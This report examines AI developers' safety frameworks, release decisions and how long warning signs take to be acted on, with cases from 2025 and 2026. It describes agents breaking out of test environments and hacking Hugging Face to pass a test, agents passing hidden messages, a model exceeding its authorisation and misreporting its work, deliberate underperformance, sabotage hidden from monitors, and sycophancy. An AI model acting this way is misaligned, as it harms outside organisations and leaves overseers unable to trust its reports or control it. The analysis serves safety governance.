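Proof of danger would have taken a long time to get. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues began about a month after the release of Claude Opus 4, and its main result was inconclusive. That result could have been a reason to drop safeguards for a company that acted only on proof of danger, but not for one that kept them until it could rule danger out.

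### Claude Mythos Preview: limiting who gets access

By April 2026, Anthropic had strong evidence that one of its models, Claude Mythos, would be dangerous if misused. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for $50 or less per run.

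Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

A filter like the one on Claude Opus 4 would have been harder to apply here. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, but thousands of security engineers look for software flaws every day to repair them. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would also block the engineers' work. Limiting access let Anthropic choose users it trusted and gave defenders time to fix flaws before more people could find them. The company released a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

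### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to release in four weeks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

Because of this doubt, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, while work that met them continued. It also began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent, tested its safeguards more heavily, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

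It's hard to tell whether this was consistent with the framework, which requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The requirement arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had not yet designated Astra as Critical. But the 2025 framework specified no safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a plan on 18 August.

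OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and set out its requirements for the model in the same announcement on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had to protect against attackers using the model and against the model taking unauthorised harmful actions.

By then, OpenAI had much stronger evidence of what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

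The evidence for Astra's safeguards was harder to judge. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too low. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds other protections, such as programs that detect hacking requests, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse wouldn't necessarily succeed in practice.

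To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI drew on a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and gave models an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, where an automatic reviewer refused to approve a model's proposed action, Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

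These results allowed OpenAI to say it had evidence of safety, and it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Six days later, it added caveats to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI explained how the cheating test related to the model's training, cautioned that the absence of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and told readers to consider evidence that the model could recognise tests. These caveats bear directly on the strength of the case for release, and would have been more useful to outsiders before the launch.

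OpenAI released Astra even though it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI partly relies on to monitor its models. When testers told it to, Astra could do badly on purpose without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI took the trend seriously, but noted that the findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

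That reasoning is defensible, because a model that can hide sabotage but doesn't attempt it causes no harm. But it makes the release depend more on propensity tests, which are the most vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested.

OpenAI combined the new safeguards with a staged release. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and planned to extend access to more defenders later. It also warned ordinary customers that the safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to hacking.

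### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision.

In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within what users had authorised and in how it told users about the work it had done.

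Other outlets gave more detail from the Journal's report. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

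A customer might, for example, ask an agent to update a company's website. The agent lacks a password, takes one from a colleague's files and reports only that the update is complete, so the customer has no reason to check for the theft.

The model was less prone than earlier ones to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off, because training a model to push through obstacles can also make it push through those that people put there deliberately.

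OpenAI's researchers raised the problems during internal testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain explained the decision to the press, but the public accounts don't identify who made it, show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or give failure rates. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

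OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, it kept the underlying model and planned to train it further for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It also planned to investigate why the behaviour had become worse. ITPro reported that OpenAI didn't say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 Astra internally. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and on 29 September OpenAI updated its system card to describe "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by that model.

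### Why these results stopped a release

These results stopped the release even though taking an unauthorised password is far less serious than killing thousands of people, and OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical threshold for exceeding instructions or misreporting work. The framework lists related problems, such as undermining safeguards, only as subjects for further research.

One reason is that OpenAI was never concerned only with severe harm. It says in its framework that its other safety work covers many less serious harms. Jain said the company had an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product, regardless of any wider risk.

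Under the framework, OpenAI can also treat a model's good behaviour as a safeguard against severe harm, arguing that a highly capable model is safe to release partly because it follows instructions and shows little sign of deception. Lapses in that behaviour would matter much less in a model that couldn't hack. But if GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, evidence that it exceeded its instructions weakened the argument for release. Misreporting weakened it further, because people who supervise an agent rely partly on its account of what it did.

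OpenAI had already seen in the Hugging Face incident what could happen when capable agents went beyond their task. On 18 August, it announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. OpenAI could now stop a launch over a result that might have led to a note in the system card a year earlier.

The decision to hold back GPT-6 Astra's successor was probably also easier because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. A company loses less by holding back a slightly newer version than by holding back its only competitive product. OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason, but it would help explain why the company released GPT-6 Astra despite the monitoring results and held back its successor.

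OpenAI later described a more formal version of this approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. This is closer to basing release on evidence of safety than the 2025 framework was. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. But review by the Safety Advisory Group sounds optional, since OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

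Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned against training the model to do better on the tests that had revealed the problem, because this might not fix the cause. If OpenAI releases a later version, it will need to include evidence from tests that the model's training didn't target.

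### How independent reviewers grade the frameworks

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. In December 2025, it scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8% and the median was 18%.

These scores look worse than they are, because the researchers compared companies in a young industry with industries that have managed serious risks for decades. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. Companies could therefore score much higher without inventing new practices.

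Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The researchers found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over decisions. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

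*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict. For example, OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over scope and honesty was cautious, but someone who had read only the 2025 framework would have had little reason to expect it, or to know how bad the results had to be to stop a launch. An important limit of the study is that the researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They also finished it before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

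The Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* covers companies' practices as well as their documents. A panel of seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | What the institute wants changed in its decision rules |
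|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | Restore the pledge to pause; replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group; make thresholds measurable |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | Make clear who has authority to decide; make thresholds measurable |

Even after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its framework still had the highest grade, partly because the other developers commit to so little. The institute gave xAI's framework a D, for example, and found that the company had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

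The institute's proposal to remove the override at OpenAI would let the Safety Advisory Group block releases rather than only advise on them. That would protect its advice from commercial pressure. It might also change the advice, because the group's members are leaders at OpenAI and may find it harder to recommend against a launch if their decision is final. A group with outside members would avoid some of that difficulty.

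The panel's grades are less exact than they look because each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before either Astra decision.

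## How long results take to be acted on, and why

*Uptake lag* is the time between a signal being available and a decision that takes account of it. A signal is available once it exists somewhere the company could look, such as a log file or a tester's notes, even if nobody has read it yet. The lag has four stages:

- *Detection*: someone notices the signal.
- *Interpretation*: someone works out what it means and how serious it is.
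- *Escalation*: the news reaches a person with the authority to act.
- *Action*: that person decides what to do.

Suppose an agent under test sends a file to an outside address on 1 March. A reviewer finds the log entry on 8 March and establishes on 10 March that the transfer wasn't a routine software update. The head of safety hears about it on 15 March and stops the test the next day. The uptake lag is 15 days: seven for detection, two for interpretation, five for escalation and one for action. Better monitoring could have saved at most seven of those days.

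Publishing a result is separate from acting on it. A company can stop a test within an hour and announce it months later, or publish a worrying result and do nothing about it. The date of an announcement therefore shows only that the company knew about the result by then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly has separate headings for detection and triage, for investigation and response, and for external reporting.

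Experts can misinterpret evidence even when they have it in front of them. In July 2025, specialists at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT agent and found two flaws. They initially thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After more analysis, they found a way past those protections that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

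### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before launch, OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions, which the company calls offline evaluations. Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour. OpenAI also ran safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly to find harm that a malicious user might do. It gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

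The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

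OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

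The testers had voiced their unease before the launch, so the uptake lag was at least four days. Detection and escalation had both worked, because the decision-makers knew what the testers had said, but they gave it too little weight. They acted within hours once the evidence from ordinary users was clear.

The user trial's good result was also weak evidence against the testers' concern. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial measured users' approval, partly through the same kind of rating, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test.

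The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers based on automated tests and user trials. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the company released the update too soon.

These criticisms are easier to make in hindsight. Testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens. A company that cancelled every update a tester disliked would release very little. But a vague remark can justify a short investigation even when it doesn't justify cancelling a release. OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, and built a quick test from those.

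OpenAI's rules for severe risks did not help here. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published nine days before the rollout, says the company prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy fits these criteria badly because OpenAI had no launch test to measure it and much of its harm would build up over many conversations.

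After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch rules:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.
- Launch tests include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

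The first of these matters most for how quickly results are acted on, because it makes testers' remarks a formal part of the decision. OpenAI didn't say how strong or widespread the testers' concern must be to stop a launch. Its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised actions and misreporting was at least consistent with the new rule.

### Eight weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face incident was contained

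The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report with dates for the agents' actions and OpenAI's responses.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that was meant only to supply software. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and some of the internet access.

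On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The server failed on 4 July, and an alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

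Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Another alert on 19 July concerned strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, identified the likely connection, told Hugging Face and began containment. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

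The lag depends on which signal one counts from. About eight weeks passed between the team's observations in late May and containment, and 22 days between the alert of 27 June and the decision to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The main problem in June came after detection. The responders identified both the test and the message board, but the on-call staff judged the activity tolerable, and more than a week later the relevant leaders still didn't know about the message board. A rule requiring staff to escalate such a finding would probably have helped more than another alarm.

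In July, none of OpenAI's alerts identified the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI already had an automatic reviewer that checked agents' actions in its products, but hadn't used it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July activity while the message board and internet access were available. Agents based on this model then found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. An earlier response could have kept some of that experience out of the model's training.

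OpenAI has since set time limits. In August, it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the activity probably breaches a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June could not simply have let the test continue while its significance was unclear.

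The rule has drawbacks. False alarms will interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. The rule also can't help with activity that the monitors miss. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported flaws from a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

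### Other incidents in 2026

Models from several other developers reached external systems in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists when most of these cases became public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's cases to April.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Response |
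|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Began stopping the test on 19 July; announced a training pause on 18 August |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Not stated | 30 July | Reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Not stated | 18 September | Confirmed the cases after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |
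| Meta's Muse and one company | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | Blamed a misconfigured test run by an outside firm, Irregular |
| OpenAI and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Not stated |
| OpenAI research model and the internet | September | By about 20 September | Late September | Paused training until 1 October |

The gap between the second and fourth columns includes both the time a company took to notice an incident and the time it then took to disclose it. Google's disclosure came at least 110 days after the incidents in May. Google may have known about them the same week and been slow to publish, or it may have found them only after the newspaper's inquiry and published quickly.

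The public dates in the Medicare case allow only a rough estimate of how long the incident took to detect and then to disclose. If OpenAI first learned of it in August, detection took six to eleven weeks, and up to six more weeks passed before the report of 10 September.

Anthropic found its cases by going back through old records. The evidence had existed since the incidents took place, but it was scattered among 141,000 test runs. If each of the three break-ins appeared in just one run, a reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Companies that don't check all their runs, at least automatically, can therefore have a long lag between an incident and its discovery without knowing it.

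OpenAI carried out a similar review after July. By 23 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number depends on how thoroughly OpenAI looked as well as how often its agents misbehaved, so a company that has reported fewer cases doesn't necessarily have safer models.

Outsiders sometimes detect an incident before anyone knows whose agents were involved. KTVU reports that the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

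### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research environments where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored this work one type of task at a time. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the incident.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, for two weeks, on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August but didn't say when it had started, so the 29 days between tracing the incident and the announcement don't show how long the company took to act.

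Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training and evaluation runs continued. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped all reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at about 20 September.

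According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company moved training and testing into environments without internet access during the pause. It then had teams of AI agents attack these environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

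OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. Such a route could still exist, and the assurance again depends on the monitors working.

OpenAI didn't announce the resumption until 23 October. For the 22 days in between, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the training was still paused.

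### The UK institute's results on GPT-6 Astra

The public can also wait weeks for results that a developer may already have. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute published results from tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

The institute ran the tests in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to, Astra completed attacks on targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

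These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's own cheating test, in which Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because the tests used different tasks and settings. The institute also counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate could partly come from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack.

OpenAI may have had the institute's results when it made its decision, even though they were published later. The institute tested the model before release and could have shared its findings privately. But customers deciding in early September whether to give Astra access to their systems had OpenAI's reassuring result without the institute's worrying one, so the uptake lag for them could begin only on 28 September.

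### How long developers test before release

Signals missed before a release can only be found afterwards, when the model already has users. The time allowed for testing therefore affects how many decisions come too late to influence the launch.

OpenAI reportedly gave testers six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. But OpenAI's *GPT-4* says the company spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model using lessons from adversarial testing, which means improving the model's behaviour as well as testing it.

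According to a source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, testers did not discover some dangerous capabilities until two months into testing. A test of a few weeks might have missed them.

OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, into about a week. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) also reports that the Safety Advisory Group had limited time to analyse the results. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the schedule had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It also said it had initially held back some features to continue its safety work.

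One source told reporters that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A fixed launch date limits what a company can do with test results. If results arrive two days before the launch, the company has two days to interpret them, tell the right people and fix any problems.

Some testers of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had only days to test it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which retells a Financial Times report, quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should have been more cautious with newer models, not less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other complaints. One was that OpenAI had promised to give some models extra training on dangerous tasks to see how capable they could become, but had reportedly done so only with older, weaker ones. The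 other was that it tested unfinished checkpoints rather than the models it released.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

That answer is partly convincing. A company can run thousands of automated tests overnight, and testers in 2025 had a much better idea of what to look for than those who examined GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum's guide also allows for assessments that last only days. But automation does little to shorten a trial with human participants, and it doesn't give experts more time to explore a model or managers more time to consider the results. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it showed that its shorter process found as many problems as a longer one would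 on the same model.

For models released in 2026, there are public dates for some decisions but no comparable totals for testing time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. Those 27 days don't measure testing time, because OpenAI had begun testing earlier and spent part of the period strengthening safeguards. They do show that a serious result no longer had to be dealt with in the last few days before a launch.

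The faster a company improves its models, the more progress it gives up during a fixed period of testing. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that spends a month testing gives up about as much progress as it would have in two months a year earlier.

### Does competition lengthen the lag?

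Competition is a common explanation for rushed testing and slow responses. Delay costs the developer money, much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people, and rivals may not wait.

The argument can be put in a simple formula. Let C be what a delay costs the developer, and p the chance that the delay prevents a serious harm. Let D be the part of that harm that would fall on the developer, and E the part that would fall on everyone else. A developer that considers only its own interests will delay if

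p × D > C

Counting everyone's interests, and treating C as the whole cost of the delay, it should delay if

p × (D + E) > C

Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $50 million and has a 5% chance of preventing $2 billion in harm, of which $400 million would fall on the developer. The delay would save the developer only an expected $20 million, so it releases the model, even though waiting would save everyone together an expected $100 million. Rivals make this worse by taking customers from a company that waits, which raises the cost of delay. They also lower the chance that a delay prevents harm if they would release something equally dangerous anyway.

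There is good evidence that delay sets AI companies back. OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A commenter on the post, RogerDearnaley, adds that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

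However, the costs of a delay can be smaller than they first appear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. Anthropic could also afford to wait more easily than most companies, since it had just raised $81 billion on the stock market.

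In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that caution can be an advantage. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial competition also creates a race to the bottom. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures for how often rivals have changed their practices.

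The evidence also supports the claim that much of the harm falls on others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services. None of them had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The people who received bad advice from the sycophantic GPT-4o hadn't chosen that risk either. But OpenAI also bore some of the harm. Its agents compromised its research systems, which it had to rebuild, and it lost weeks of training. Those losses gave it a selfish reason to respond faster next time.

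Whether rivals wait is harder to establish. In its account of the o3 tests, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, but its sources were anonymous. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was speeding up in the year that OpenAI paused twice.

Yet companies have waited without any guarantee that others would. OpenAI paused training in August and September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed its next model, and according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay. These cases count against the strong form of the argument, that competition forces every company to carry on. They don't show that competition has no effect, because companies announce the launches they stop but rarely the ones they rush. Most of these cases also came after the Hugging Face incident, when another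 accident would have been especially embarrassing.

Competition explains short testing periods better than it explains the slow response to the Hugging Face warnings. In June, the on-call staff were deciding whether to stop an internal test, not whether to launch a product, and the model behind most of the later trouble was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's account, staff didn't recognise some signals as serious, and leaders didn't hear about them. Pressure to keep research moving may have made staff reluctant to interrupt the test, but the account doesn't mention this. An agreement among companies to slow down would give testers more time before a launch, but on-call staff would still need clear rules about which signals to escalate and who may stop the work. A company can adopt those rules whatever its rivals do.

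## How trust in a test changes the time of release

A developer whose model has passed a quick test can release the model or wait for a slower test. The choice depends partly on *trust in the test*, meaning how much the result should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk. A test deserves a lot of trust if a pass should lower that estimate from 10% to 1%. If a pass should lower it only to 9%, the developer learns very little, even if the result comes quickly.

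Trust in the tester is separate from trust in the test, and depends on whether the people who ran the test did it competently and reported it honestly. There can be reason to trust one and doubt the other, for example when a careful, independent evaluator uses a test that the model recognises, or when a company that badly wants a good result uses an excellent test.

Auditing mainly addresses trust in the tester. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and Brundage and colleagues do not yet consider the top two feasible.

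An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised doubts about both the evaluator's independence and its measurements. METR (2026) did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also had doubts about its own measurements, which were unrelated to OpenAI's control over the post.

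### A worked example

Suppose that, based on earlier models, a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, such as a readiness to use passwords nobody gave it. A quick test catches 70% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 would have the flaw and 900 wouldn't. The test would pass 30 of the flawed models and 810 of the sound ones. Since 30 of the 840 models that pass would be flawed, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3.6%.

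If a model recognises half the tests and behaves well whenever it does, the catch rate falls to 35%. Now 65 flawed models pass along with the 810 sound ones. A pass therefore leaves a 7.4% chance of a flaw, about twice as high as before, but the developer sees the same result in both cases.

In general, if π is the chance of a flaw before the test, t is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate, the chance that remains after a pass is

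p = π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

A failed test is also weaker evidence of a flaw when the model recognises some tests. In the first case, 70 of the 160 models that fail are flawed (44%), compared with 35 of 125 (28%) in the second.

Doubts about the tester can have a similar effect on outsiders. Suppose the test catches 70% of flaws, but customers think the developer would announce half of its failures as passes. After an announced pass, customers would put the chance of a flaw at 7.1%, while a developer that saw a real pass would put it at 3.6%. An auditor could remove this difference by confirming the result. Confirmation wouldn't help if the model recognises the test, because the result would still be misleading.

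### When to wait for a slower test

Let p be the remaining chance of a flaw, L the harm that a flaw would cause after release, s the share of remaining flaws that the slower test would catch, and c the cost of the delay. If the developer releases now, the expected harm is p × L. If it waits, it pays c and still faces the flaws that the slower test misses, which cost p × (1 − s) × L on average. Waiting is better if

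c + p × (1 − s) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × s × L > c

Suppose the slower test catches 95% of flaws, a flaw would do $100 million of harm, and the delay would cost $6 million.

| Situation | Chance of a flaw | Expected harm that waiting prevents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quick test | 10% | $9.5 million | Wait |
| Pass on a quick test that catches 70% of flaws | 3.6% | $3.4 million | Release |
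| Pass on a quick test that catches 35% of flaws | 7.4% | $7.1 million | Wait |
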